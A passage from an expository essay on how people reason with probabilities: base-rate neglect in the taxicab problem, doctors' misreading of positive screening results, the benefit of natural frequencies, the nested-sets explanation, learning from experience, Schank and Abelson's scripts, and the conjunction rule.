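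Bar-Hillel also tried making the base rate and the evidence equally specific. In one problem, a pumping station has two similar motors, one of which has caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%. After a new breakdown, a testing device that is right four times out of five points to the second motor. This makes the base rate a fact about each motor. The median answer among 39 people was 40%, almost exactly right. In the other problem, the victim heard an intercom in the cab but did not see the cab's color. Intercoms are installed in 80% of the smaller company's cabs and 20% of the larger company's. This makes the evidence another general statistic. The median answer among 35 people was 48%.

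The results fit the account less neatly than these two medians suggest. All seven problems of these two kinds had the same correct answer, but their medians ranged from 38% to 75%, and 80% was still the most common answer overall. Bar-Hillel designed the problems to fit the account, never asked participants to rate relevance, and did not claim to have a theory of what makes information seem relevant.

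### Causal and incidental base rates

Tversky and Kahneman focused on causes. They called a base rate causal if it suggests a reason why any member of the group is more likely to have one outcome than another, and incidental if it doesn't. The number of Green and Blue cabs in a city is incidental because it doesn't indicate whether a Green cab is more dangerous than a Blue one.

Tversky and Kahneman changed one sentence to make the base rate causal. The two companies were now roughly equal in size, but Green cabs were involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents. The odds that the cab was Blue, before considering the witness's evidence, are still 15 to 85, and the correct answer is still 41%. The median answer fell from 80% to 60%, about halfway to the correct one, although individual answers varied widely. Presumably people inferred that Green drivers were reckless or incompetent, which gave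 them a reason to suspect any particular Green cab.

Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Icek Ajzen that found a similar difference in judgments about exam results. Participants read a short account of a student's ability and judged the probability that the student had passed an exam. Some were told that 75% of the class had passed, and others that 75% had failed, which suggested that the exam was easy or hard. Switching between these two versions changed the judged probability of success by 34 percentage points. Other participants were told that a psychologist had deliberately chosen a sample in which 75% had passed or failed, so the proportion was unrelated to the exam's difficulty. Here the switch changed the answers by only 12 points. This smaller effect was still statistically significant, so people still gave the incidental base rate some weight.

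Causes can't be the whole explanation, however. The number of cabs is just as incidental in the intercom problem as in the original, yet people used it there. Tversky and Kahneman took this to mean that people also use an incidental base rate when the evidence about the case is no more specific than the base rate. In the cab experiment, the revised sentence also gives the share of *accidents*, which the question calls for, whereas the original gives the share of cabs and leaves readers to assume that both companies' cabs are equally accident-prone. Some of the improvement may have come from readers no longer having to make that assumption.

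### Clusters of answers

A median of 60% could mean that most people weighed the base rate against the witness, or that some used only the base rate and others only the witness. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, looked at the whole distribution of answers. They recruited participants online and promised a bonus for answers within 5 percentage points of the correct one. In their version, 25% of the cabs are Green and 75% Blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab was Green. The correct odds that it was Green are 25/75 × 80/20, or 4 to 3, a probability of 57%.

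Another group received the same numbers as an urn problem, in the style of the older experiments with poker chips. Green balls make up 80% of urn A and 20% of urn B. A computer picks urn A with a probability of 25% or urn B with 75%, then draws a green ball from the urn it picked. What is the probability that it picked urn A?

The average answer to the urn problem was 52%, which is close to correct, but individual answers clustered at 25%, 50% and 80%. Many participants simply repeated the base rate or the proportion of green balls. With cabs, far more people answered 80% and the cluster at 50% almost vanished. On average, people gave the evidence too little weight in the urn problem and too much in the cab problem, although the arithmetic was identical. This helps explain why psychologists before and after 1974 reported opposite errors. When Bordalo and colleagues gave the same people both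 problems, much of the change came from individuals who used the base rate for urns and switched to the witness for cabs.

Their explanation is that people attend to some features of a problem and leave out the rest. Each feature comes with a number, and a person multiplies only the numbers for the features that have caught their attention. For the cab problem, this gives:

| What the person attends to | Weight for Green | Weight for Blue | Answer | Contrast |
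|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cabs only | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Witness only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.15 | 57% | 0.14 |
| Neither | equal | equal | 50% | 0 |

In the model, two things draw attention to a row of the table: its contrast, shown in the last column, and its prominence. Contrast measures how sharply the row favors one hypothesis, and is the difference between the two weights divided by their sum. Prominence is how strongly the wording brings a feature to mind. Each person uses the row with the highest total of contrast and prominence, plus a random element that differs between people. The table shows why so few people combine the base rate with the witness's accuracy. The two point in opposite directions, so considering both leaves the hypotheses nearly even, while considering either alone clearly favors one.

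To test contrast, the researchers kept the base rate for urn A at 15% and raised the proportion of green balls in it from 70% to 90%. People moved between clusters. The share answering with the base rate fell from 32.8% to 23.4%, and the share answering with the proportion of green balls rose from 15.5% to 22.8%. The share within 5 points of the correct answer did not increase. If people had combined the two numbers, most answers should have risen somewhat instead.

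To test prominence, they made the urn problem read more like the cab problem. They called the containers the Green Jar and the Blue Jar, and said that a marble's color matched its jar 80% of the time. The ratio of people who answered 80% to people who gave the base rate was 0.8 with the original wording and 2.2 with the new wording. They also changed the cab problem in the other direction by calling the witness "very unreliable" and stressing that a "large majority" of the cabs were Blue. More people then used the base rate. This test is less convincing because a reader could take "very unreliable" as a reason to distrust the 80% figure.

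The researchers also asked participants to explain in their own words how they had reached their answers, and then to pick the features they had considered from a list. Those who picked only the choice of urn or the numbers of cabs were about 42 percentage points more likely to have answered with the base rate. This is weaker evidence than the effects of the wording, because people might pick whatever fits the answer they have just given. But the explanations they wrote before seeing the list also helped predict their answers.

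Two further changes produced errors that simple base-rate neglect would not predict. When the question asked only whether the ball came from urn A, without mentioning urn B, the share of people who answered 20% rose from 7.3% to 19.2%. They had apparently multiplied 25% by 80% and stopped, which put urn A below its base rate although the evidence favored it. When the computer drew five green balls and four blue ones instead of a single green ball, the share answering with the base rate rose from 26.5% to 39.8%, although the correct answer is the same because each blue ball cancels a green one.

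These results are hard to reconcile with a single heuristic that people apply whatever the wording. A fixed habit of neglecting base rates, as people tend to do with cabs, or of clinging to them, as they tend to do with urns, would show up in both problems. Kahneman's broader idea of substitution is easier to reconcile with them, since Bordalo and colleagues describe their model as a form of it. Resemblance also has a role, because one feature in the model is whether the evidence matches the hypothesis, as a green ball matches a mostly green urn. But this feature competes with others for people's attention.

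Like Bar-Hillel's account, the model doesn't explain why a given wording makes one feature prominent, so researchers have to rely on intuition and then check by measuring attention. It does predict which way answers will move once a feature becomes more noticeable. It also offers another explanation of the causal cab problem, in which mentioning accidents simply makes the base rate harder to overlook. The experiments so far don't settle whether the inference about reckless drivers has a separate effect on answers.

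### Is 41% the only defensible answer?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that participants are right when they answer 80%. In his view, the relevant group is the witness's own identifications, 80% of which are true. He argued that their accuracy depends on eyesight and lighting, not on how many Green cabs the city has.

Cohen's argument is a more careful version of the tempting one. The number of Green cabs doesn't affect how well the witness sees, but it does affect how many of the witness's "Blue" reports are wrong, because the witness could mistake any Green cab for a Blue one. Cohen would be right if the court had found that 80% of the witness's "Blue" reports were true. In Tversky and Kahneman's wording, the court found instead that the witness correctly identified 80% of the cabs of each color. A hurried reader could easily confuse the two findings, which may explain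 some of the 80% answers.

Cohen's question about the relevant group is harder to dismiss when applied to the cabs. The calculation uses all cabs in the city, but Blue cabs may be more common at night or in that neighborhood. Bar-Hillel agreed that the share of Blue cabs in that part of town should replace the citywide figure if it is known, but said the citywide figure still counts if the local share is only an estimate. So the answer of 41% assumes that the city's mix is the best guide available. An answer of 80%, however, assumes that a Blue cab and a Green cab were equally likely before the witness testified. For that to be true, each Blue cab would have to be almost six times as likely as each Green cab to be in such an accident, and nothing in the problem suggests this. People don't seem to believe it either, since nearly all of them say 15% when there is no witness.

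In 1983 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum raised a different difficulty: a witness who knows that most cabs are Green may say "Green" when in doubt and "Blue" only when fairly sure. Suppose that the court tested the witness with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, and that on the street the witness adjusts to the city's mix to make as few mistakes as possible. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell faint signals apart, the witness would recognize about 43% of Blue cabs but mistake only about 3% of Green ones for Blue. The likelihood ratio would rise from 4 to about 14, and the probability that the cab was Blue would be about 71%.

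One of Tversky and Kahneman's results suggests that some people may have a witness like this in mind. They asked a separate group how likely the witness was to say "Blue". The correct answer is 29%, as the table of 100 accidents shows, but the typical answer was 15%. If the witness says "Blue" 15 times in 100 and recognizes 12 of the 15 Blue cabs, then 12 of the 15 reports are right, which is 80%. The two popular answers, 15% and 80%, are therefore consistent with each other but not with the problem, because this witness would mistake only 3 of the 85 Green cabs for Blue, and the court found an error rate of 20%. Since different people answered the two questions, each group may just have repeated the number that seemed most relevant to its question.

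Birnbaum is right in theory that the 41% answer requires the witness to behave on the street as in the test. But the problem says that the court reproduced the conditions of that night, so this is the natural assumption. The objection also can't explain the suicide problem, where people neglect the base rate even though there is no witness who could adjust.

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued more broadly that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. On Koehler's reading of the literature, people almost always use base rates to some degree, and they use them more when they have learned them from experience or when the base rates are more informative than the evidence about the case. Koehler also argued that few real tasks fit Bayes' rule neatly, because base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable. Researchers should therefore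 not count a departure from the rule as an error, in Koehler's view, until they have checked the rule's assumptions and found out what people were trying to do.

The second argument is stronger than the first. A court dealing with a real accident would have to decide which cabs to count, and the city's mix might be a poor guide. But the claim that people almost always use base rates is more accurate for groups than for individuals. Average answers usually shift when the base rate does, yet many people in the cab problem simply give the witness's accuracy as their answer and show no sign of having used the base rate.

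Koehler's critics mostly agreed that the subject needed more careful treatment but resisted his other claims. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) defended laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard. *Nuancing should not imply neglecting* (1996) warned against treating the errors as "explained away". McCauley's *First things first* (1996) questioned the distinction both sides drew between base rates and other evidence, arguing that under Bayes' rule a base rate differs only in coming first. Multiplying 15/85 by 4 gives the same result in either order, so a juror who hears the witness first and learns about the cabs afterward should also end up at 41%.

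In *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, Koehler (1997) agreed with one critic that the interpretation of the findings depends on the hypothesis a researcher sets out to test. For example, the 60% median in the causal cab problem counts as neglect of base rates if researchers start by assuming that people follow Bayes' rule, but as evidence that people use base rates if they start by assuming that people ignore them. Koehler thought the first assumption was no longer useful.

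## What a positive medical test means

Doctors face something like the taxicab problem whenever a test comes back positive. The test takes the place of the witness, and the base rate is the disease's prevalence, the share of people in the relevant group who have it. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys published answers from doctors and students at Harvard to a question of this kind. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if you know nothing about the person's symptoms?

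### One ill person among 51 positive results

The correct answer is about 2%. Suppose that 1,000 people take the test. One of them has the disease and, if the test misses nobody, tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, also test positive. So about 51 people test positive, and only one of them has the disease.

In the Harvard group, 18% gave this answer and 45% said 95% (Johnson and Tubau, 2015, *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*). Manrai and colleagues put the same question to 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students in 2014, 36 years later, and got nearly the same results. Fourteen of them, or 23%, gave the correct answer, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, and 27 said 95%, according to Greenspun (2015), in *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math*.

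The question doesn't mention the test's sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive. This omission can't justify the popular answer, because the chance of disease is about 2% if the test detects every ill person and lower if it misses some. The test is still quite informative, since with perfect sensitivity its likelihood ratio is 100% divided by 5%, or 20. A positive result therefore raises the chance of disease from 0.1% to about 2%, which is still low because the disease is rare.

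People who answer 95% have presumably subtracted 5% from 100%. They would be right if 5% of positive results were false, but the false-positive rate is the share of healthy people who test positive. In *When doctors meet numbers*, a survey of 281 medical students and doctors, respondents often disagreed about what "false-positive rate" means. Some of the people who said 95% may therefore have misunderstood the term, although a patient would still hear the wrong number. A hurried reader of the taxicab problem may similarly misunderstand what the court found out about the witness.

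This excuse is weaker for a problem that the physician David Eddy made well known, because the problem states what each percentage refers to. In the version in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995), 1% of 40-year-old women who go for routine screening have breast cancer. A woman with breast cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. If a woman's mammogram is positive, the chance that she has breast cancer is 7.8%. Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 of 100 doctors put it between 70% and 80%. These answers are close to the test's sensitivity, which is the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive. This suggests that many of the doctors mistook the sensitivity for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

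A positive result on the same test can therefore mean very different things for different patients. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* gives the example of a prenatal screening test for certain chromosomal conditions, which affect about 1 in 1,000 pregnancies in women aged 20 and 1 in 38 in women aged 42. After a positive result, the chance that the pregnancy is affected is 2% for the younger women and 34% for the older ones.

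The newest survey suggests that doctors still find these problems hard. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight of them, with all figures stated as percentages, to 30 doctors from two German hospitals and 56 students of psychology or medicine. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. Four problems offered a choice of four answers, and about 74% of responses to those were wrong, roughly what guessing would produce.

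Participants also rated how sure they were of each answer. When Hefter and colleagues weighted the answers by confidence, the wrong ones outweighed the right ones, partly because there were so many more of them. This doesn't show that people felt surer when they were wrong. Doctors did not score significantly better than students. Specialists and senior doctors did better than residents, but the groups had only 19 and 11 people, and good reasoners may be more likely to reach senior posts.

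### The same problem in counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought much of the difficulty came from the percentages. They imagined an old doctor in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people in her life. Ten of them had a certain disease, and 8 of those 10 had a particular symptom. Of the 990 without the disease, 95 also had the symptom. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, the doctor only needs to remember that 8 of the 103 people she has seen with it had the disease.

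These counts are natural frequencies, meaning counts of cases from a single population. The mammogram problem looks like this in the two formats:

| | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | A woman has a 1% chance of having breast cancer | 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer |
| Women with cancer | Each has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram | 8 of the 10 have a positive mammogram |
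| Women without cancer | Each has a 9.6% chance of a positive mammogram | 95 of the 990 have a positive mammogram |
| Calculation | (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) | 8 ÷ (8 + 95) |
| Answer | 7.8% | 8 of 103, or 7.8% |

The calculation on the right is shorter because the counts already include the base rate. False positives outnumber true ones only because there are far more women without cancer than with it. Anyone who compares 95 with 8 has taken this into account, even without reading the first line of the problem. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage concluded that it is perfectly rational to ignore the base rate when the information is given as counts like these.

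Not all counts have this advantage. Saying that 80 of every 100 women with cancer test positive, as do about 10 of every 100 women without it, makes the two groups look equally large, so the reader still has to multiply to account for the base rate.

To test the idea, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems, including the mammogram and taxicab problems, to 60 students at the University of Salzburg who did not know Bayes' rule. Some versions gave all three figures. Others gave only the two that the answer requires, for example that 103 of every 1,000 women test positive and that 8 of every 1,000 have cancer and test positive. The students wrote down their reasoning, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if both the number and the method were right. The shares of correct answers were:

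| | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Three figures | 16% | 46% |
| Two figures | 28% | 50% |

Giving people fewer figures helped, but changing the format helped much more. In a second experiment, 15 students at the University of Konstanz worked on problems that gave either the probability that one woman had cancer or tested positive, or the percentage of women who did. Both require the same multiplication, so Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted that mentioning groups of people would make no difference. The students solved 66 of 540 problems with probabilities for an individual and 60 of 540 with percentages of a group.

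The written reasoning also showed what people did wrong. In the Salzburg problems with three probabilities, about 23% of the answers were the sensitivity itself or a slight adjustment of it, more than the share of correct answers. Some students subtracted the false-positive rate from the sensitivity. Both methods neglect the base rate. For the mammogram problem, they give 80% and 70.4%, almost exactly the ends of the range in which Eddy's doctors answered. But the most common mistake across all versions was to stop after finding the share of women who have cancer *and* test positive, which is 0.8%. This uses the base rate but ignores the false positives, so the answer is far too low.

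Doctors also benefit from natural frequencies. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer reported in 1998 that doctors solved diagnostic problems correctly 10% of the time with probabilities and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, which cites the 10% figure, adds that doctors working with probabilities often mistook the sensitivity for the chance of disease. In one problem, about a stool test for colon cancer, the correct answer was about 5%, but 24 experienced doctors given the same information gave answers from 1% to 99%.

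### Why most people still fail

Those results were unusually good. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs published a meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments. On average, 4% of participants solved the problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). People were therefore six times as likely to succeed with counts, but about three-quarters still failed.

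Results also vary widely around the averages. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an earlier version of the analysis covering 30 papers, found that counts made less difference when both formats came with a diagram or when the problem gave only the two figures needed. In Bramwell, West and Salmon (2006), no midwife solved a problem about prenatal screening, even with natural frequencies. By contrast, nearly 90% of students who were good with numbers solved a short, simply worded problem about red and green apples.

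Weber and colleagues studied how people use the counts. They gave two problems to 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. In one problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin, and all 10 have fresh needle marks. So do 190 of the 99,990 people who are not addicted. The students had to work out what proportion of the people with fresh needle marks are addicted, which is 10 out of 200, or 5%. Each student received one problem in counts and the other in probabilities, and wrote down every step.

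Almost half of the students who received counts (49%) turned them back into probabilities before calculating. Only 18% of those who received probabilities turned them into counts. For the heroin problem, success depended much more on the format in which students calculated than on the format they had read:

| Format of the problem | Format of the calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
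| Probabilities | Counts | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |
| Counts | Probabilities | 9% |

Weber and colleagues attribute the switch to habit. German schools teach students to solve such problems with probabilities, and people often stick to a familiar method when an easier one is available. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins taught people a complicated way to measure water with three jars. Most kept using it on later problems that had a much simpler solution, and many could not solve a problem where only the simple method worked. Some of the Regensburg students may also have thought that counting people was not proper mathematics.

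The difference in the table is larger than what a student would gain by switching methods, because the students chose their own. Those who saw that counts were easier may have understood the problem better to begin with. The question also asked for a "proportion", which encourages people to answer with a percentage, whereas most experiments with natural frequencies ask for an answer in the form "__ out of __". Fewer people may convert the counts when the question has that form. Even so, converting them clearly removes their advantage, which explains some of the failures.

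Other people fail because they lose track of which group a number describes. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments on medical screening with 4,909 adults. A typical problem in the usual wording says that 12 of every 15 "such women" will test positive, and later that 799 of every 9,985 "such women" will. The improved version names the group each time and introduces the second figure with "in addition to those 12 women", a cue to add the numbers. People gave more correct answers with natural frequencies than with probabilities, but only when the problems used the improved wording. So the way researchers wrote the problems may partly explain why natural frequencies had only a small effect in some earlier studies.

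### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's explanation draws on evolution. People and other animals have always learned about risks by meeting one case after another, but percentages became common only in the nineteenth century, so the mind should be better prepared for counts than for percentages. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made the stronger claim that the mind has a specialized mechanism that works on frequencies but not on the probability of a single event.

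When Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the Harvard question in counts, 72% of participants solved it, compared with 18% of the original group. But the new version also stated that the test detects everyone with the disease and explained what a false positive is, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the format. Better evidence for the effect of counts comes from other versions, in which they converted the problem piece by piece. Participants did better with each change. The benefit shrank by about half when the information came in counts but the question asked for the probability of a single event, or the other way round.

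According to the main rival account, people do better when they can see how groups fit inside one another. Tversky and Kahneman suggested this in 1983, and Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman developed it in 2007. The 8 women who have cancer and test positive are among the 103 who test positive, and the answer is the smaller group's share of the larger one. Psychologists call such groups nested sets. According to Barbey and Sloman, people can reason about sets of any kind, so anything that makes the nesting obvious should help, whether or not it involves counting people.

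Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez tested this in 2001 with problems that described one person's chances, such as 10 chances in 100 of being infected, instead of numbers of people. Chances helped about as much as natural frequencies when they had the same nested structure. This is evidence against a mechanism that handles only frequencies. Its defenders can reply that readers may treat 100 chances like 100 people, but then the mechanism no longer depends on real frequencies.

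The two accounts also differ on who should benefit from counts. If counts set off an automatic process, they should help people whether or not they are good with numbers. In a study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found that natural frequencies mainly helped those with high numeracy, or skill with numbers. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, also found that individual differences in thinking predicted success. Both results fit deliberate reasoning about sets better than an automatic process. They don't rule out an evolved sensitivity to frequencies, since a person who has one could still need some skill to read a written problem and work out the answer.

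On the whole, the evidence favors nested sets as an explanation of why written counts help. The improved wording in the screening problems also fits this account, because it kept the same counts and only made the groups clearer. The evolutionary account was still valuable because it led Gigerenzer and Hoffrage to ask how people would come across such information outside a textbook.

A third idea, proposed by Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum in 2007, is that people reason by picturing what causes what. Cancer causes positive mammograms, so the sensitivity is easy to understand, but a false-positive rate given without a cause doesn't fit that picture. They therefore told some participants that a harmless cyst can also cause a positive mammogram. The share of correct answers rose from about 25% to about 45%, although the cyst doesn't change the false-positive rate or the correct answer, according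 to *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences* (Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage, 2015).

The problem gave only percentages, so people can improve a great deal without counts. Stating a cause may also help readers see the women with false positives as a separate group, in which case this explanation overlaps with the nested-sets explanation. But the effect of stating a cause is less well established than that of natural frequencies. Sirota and colleagues describe the evidence for it as somewhat mixed, citing later experiments by McNair and Feeney.

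### What the 1996 dispute was about

Gigerenzer's 1996 exchange with Kahneman and Tversky also centered on counts. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people make large, systematic errors about frequencies too, and that asking for frequencies instead of probabilities is no "panacea against base-rate neglect". They also complained that Gigerenzer had ignored their own 1983 discovery that thinking in frequencies reduces another error of probability judgment.

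Gigerenzer replied that he had never claimed that frequencies remove every error. He and Hoffrage had specified which counts should help and had correctly predicted that percentages of a group would not. He also said that he had cited Kahneman and Tversky's earlier discovery in every article they mentioned, and that they had been the first to show the effect for the other error but not for base-rate neglect.

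He also called their explanation of the effect vague. They had said that frequencies make the correct answer "transparent", and he compared this to the doctors in Molière who explain that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. If nobody can say what makes an answer transparent, calling it transparent only repeats that more people get it right.

The meta-analysis supports Kahneman and Tversky's warning, since most people still fail with natural frequencies. But the format makes a large difference, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explained precisely why it makes the calculation easier. Gigerenzer's complaint about "transparent" was also fair at the time. Later researchers answered much of it by specifying that the nested groups have to be visible, and by testing versions of the problems that showed or hid them. Their work supports the kind of explanation that Kahneman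 and Tversky preferred but had not worked out in that detail.

### Learning from cases instead of reading about them

In all these experiments, people read a summary of the statistics, but they tend to do better when they see the cases one by one. In 1982 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Lee Roy Beach showed participants the symptoms and diagnoses of 100 patients in sequence and asked for the chance that a patient with a positive result had the disease. Their average answer was closer to Bayes' rule than that of people who had read the probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage note that averages don't show how many individuals reasoned well. But Sirota and colleagues cite more recent experiments, by Armstrong and Spaniol in 2017 and by Schulze and Hertwig in 2021, which also found that people judge better from experience than from written descriptions. These findings support Lejarraga and Hertwig's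 argument that psychologists began to find people irrational partly because they stopped letting participants learn from experience.

This is probably for the same reason that natural frequencies are easy to use. Someone who remembers 8 patients with the symptom and the disease, and 95 with only the symptom, doesn't need to know that the disease affects 1 person in 100, because those counts already reflect it. But an explicit base rate such as "1 in 1,000" is a separate fact that a reader has to recognize as relevant and then combine correctly with the accuracy of the test. Many people fail at one of these steps, and the clusters of answers to the taxicab problem suggest that they often leave a number out.

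Experience does not guarantee good judgment. Gluck and Bower's participants still neglected base rates after diagnosing 250 imaginary patients. A real doctor using the test in the Harvard question would see about 50 false alarms for every real case, and would learn this only by finding out what happened to each patient. A hospital specialist mostly sees people whom other doctors already suspect of being ill, so the specialist's memory would be a poor guide to screening healthy people. For rare diseases, doctors need published figures, and the way those figures are written matters a good deal.

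The difference between experience and description also weakens the support Halpern and Hitchcock drew from people's difficulty with explicit statistics. A person who can't combine a stated prevalence with a false-positive rate may still know from experience roughly how often buses are late or neighbors return what they borrow.

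## Scripts and detailed scenarios as guides to what will happen

Experience teaches people roughly how often things happen, and it also gives them scripts for familiar situations. Someone who has eaten in many restaurants knows what comes next in the meal, who does it and why. Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist there, developed the idea in the 1970s while trying to get computer programs to understand stories. This was difficult because stories leave out most of what happens. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced scripts to account for what people know about ordinary situations, and described SAM, a program that used them.

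### The restaurant script

Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, wrote that a script describes "the normal sequence of things in a familiar situation". This doesn't separate the usual from the proper, which hardly matters for restaurants, because most customers do pay the bill. The restaurant script has these parts, in a version that Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, adapted from a book by Schank and Abelson:

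| Part | In a restaurant |
|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
| Scenes | Entering, ordering, eating, exiting |
| Results | The customer is no longer hungry and has less money, and the owner has more |

Each scene consists of smaller actions. In the ordering scene, the customer reads the menu, chooses a dish and signals to the waitress, who takes the order to the cook. Most actions make the next one possible. For example, the cook can't prepare a meal until someone has ordered it. The script also has branches. Customers in a cafeteria pick up their own food, and some restaurants take payment at the table. But Schank thought the branches meet again at a few crucial points, which for restaurants are eating and paying.

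Bower and colleagues illustrate the theory with a three-sentence story in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. The story doesn't mention a waiter, a bill or anyone eating, but readers can still say that John ate lasagna and what he paid for. The first sentence brings the restaurant script to mind and puts John in the role of customer, the second supplies the food, and the script fills in the rest. If John later has tomato stains on his shirt, readers can guess that they came from the lasagna.

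Readers who fill a gap in this way are judging what probably happened, though they seldom notice it. The judgment is safe here because nearly everyone who orders a meal and pays for it has eaten in between. But readers make it from what they know about how a restaurant meal goes, without thinking about how many customers leave their food untouched.

### What students listed

If people in the same culture share scripts, they should list similar steps when each is asked to describe the same activity. Bower and colleagues tested this with 161 Stanford students. Each student listed about 20 actions, in order, for one of five activities: eating at a fancy restaurant, attending a lecture, shopping for groceries, visiting a doctor, or getting up and leaving for school. The researchers had to choose the instructions carefully, because when they asked for a completely ordinary, boring story, students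 wrote interesting stories about boring lectures or complained about waiting to see the doctor.

With clearer instructions, the lists were very similar. The 33 students who wrote about restaurants mentioned 730 actions, and just four appeared on only one student's list. The researchers also split the students in half and compared how often each half mentioned each action. The correlation was 0.88 for restaurants and between 0.80 and 0.87 for the other activities.

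An action counted as part of the script if at least a quarter of the students mentioned it. The restaurant script had 25 actions, including giving a reservation name, putting a napkin on one's lap and eating dessert. The students most often mentioned being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving.

These results show how often students mention an action, not how often diners do it. The two can differ a great deal, because people tend to leave out what goes without saying. Bower and colleagues give the example of traditional Japanese diners, who rarely think to mention taking off their shoes before entering a Japanese restaurant, although a Western visitor notices it at once. An action that everyone performs could therefore be missing from the list. People may also mention an action because it matters. In a pilot study, the actions that students mentioned most often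 were also the ones that people rated as most important.

The high correlations show only that the students agreed with each other, and two groups with the same mistaken idea of restaurants would agree just as well. To find out whether the scripts were accurate, someone would have had to observe people in restaurants.

### What people remember

Scripts also affect what people think they have read. In another experiment by Bower and colleagues, 45 students read 18 short stories, such as one about John's visit to a doctor. About half an hour later they saw a list of sentences and rated how sure they were of having read each one, from 1 (very sure they had not) to 7 (very sure they had). The average ratings were:

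| | One story of this kind | Three stories of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the story | 5.46 | 5.59 |
| Actions in the script but not in the story | 3.91 | 4.81 |
| Other false statements | 1.71 | 1.86 |

Students confidently rejected most false statements, but they were unsure about those that described actions fitting the script. Students who had also read about Bill at the dentist and Harry at the chiropractor leaned toward believing they had read about John doing these things when they had not. Bower and colleagues suggest that people store the details of each story separately, but that each story also strengthens their memory of the general script. Once the details fade, an action may seem familiar because it occurred in a different story or because it is part of the script.

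The same thing happened in another experiment, in which 18 students wrote down the stories from memory. Script actions that the text had never stated made up 19% of what they recalled if they had read one story of that kind, and about 30% if they had read two or three.

People also tend to remember events in their usual order. Twelve students studied decks of cards that each listed one step of an activity, such as going to a movie, with some steps out of place. When the students tried to put the shuffled cards back in the order they had studied, they moved the misplaced steps an average of 48% of the way toward their usual positions. Steps in an activity with no fixed order, such as a circus show, barely moved in any particular direction. An earlier attempt with completely scrambled steps had failed because students remembered that everything was mixed up and so mixed up their own answers.

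People can remember interruptions to a routine better than the routine itself. Bower and colleagues had 24 students read stories that contained routine actions, irrelevant details and interruptions, such as a diner being unable to read a French menu or a waiter spilling soup on him. The students later recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the routine actions and 32% of the irrelevant details, such as the style of print on the menu. Minor mistakes, such as a waitress bringing the wrong dish, were not reliably easier to recall than the routine actions. Interruptions were remembered better mainly when they blocked the goal or replaced it with a more urgent one.

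These findings complicate the case for learning from experience. A person who estimates from memory how often something happens may count typical actions that never took place, and may also find dramatic exceptions easiest to recall. These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, but the experiments don't show which has the larger effect, because nobody in them had to estimate a probability.

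Only one of the experiments tested what people expect while they are reading. Students took about 2.6 seconds to read a sentence when the previous sentence described the step just before it in the script, and about 0.1 seconds longer when the story had skipped a step or two. The delay did not grow steadily with the size of the gap. So readers seem to be slightly better prepared for the next step than for later ones, but this is weak evidence about how scripts affect predictions.

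### Why extra detail lowers probability

Stronger evidence comes from experiments on the conjunction rule, which says that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. Take a description that fits 100 women, 10 of whom are bank tellers. The feminist bank tellers among the 100 must all be among those 10. Even if 9 of the 10 are feminists, there are still more bank tellers than feminist bank tellers. In general, for any events A and B,

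P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A)

The last term can't be less than zero, so P(A and B) can't be greater than P(B). This is true whether or not A and B are related. The rule is useful to psychologists because they can apply it without a base rate or likelihood ratio. A person who breaks it has made inconsistent judgments, whatever the true probabilities are.

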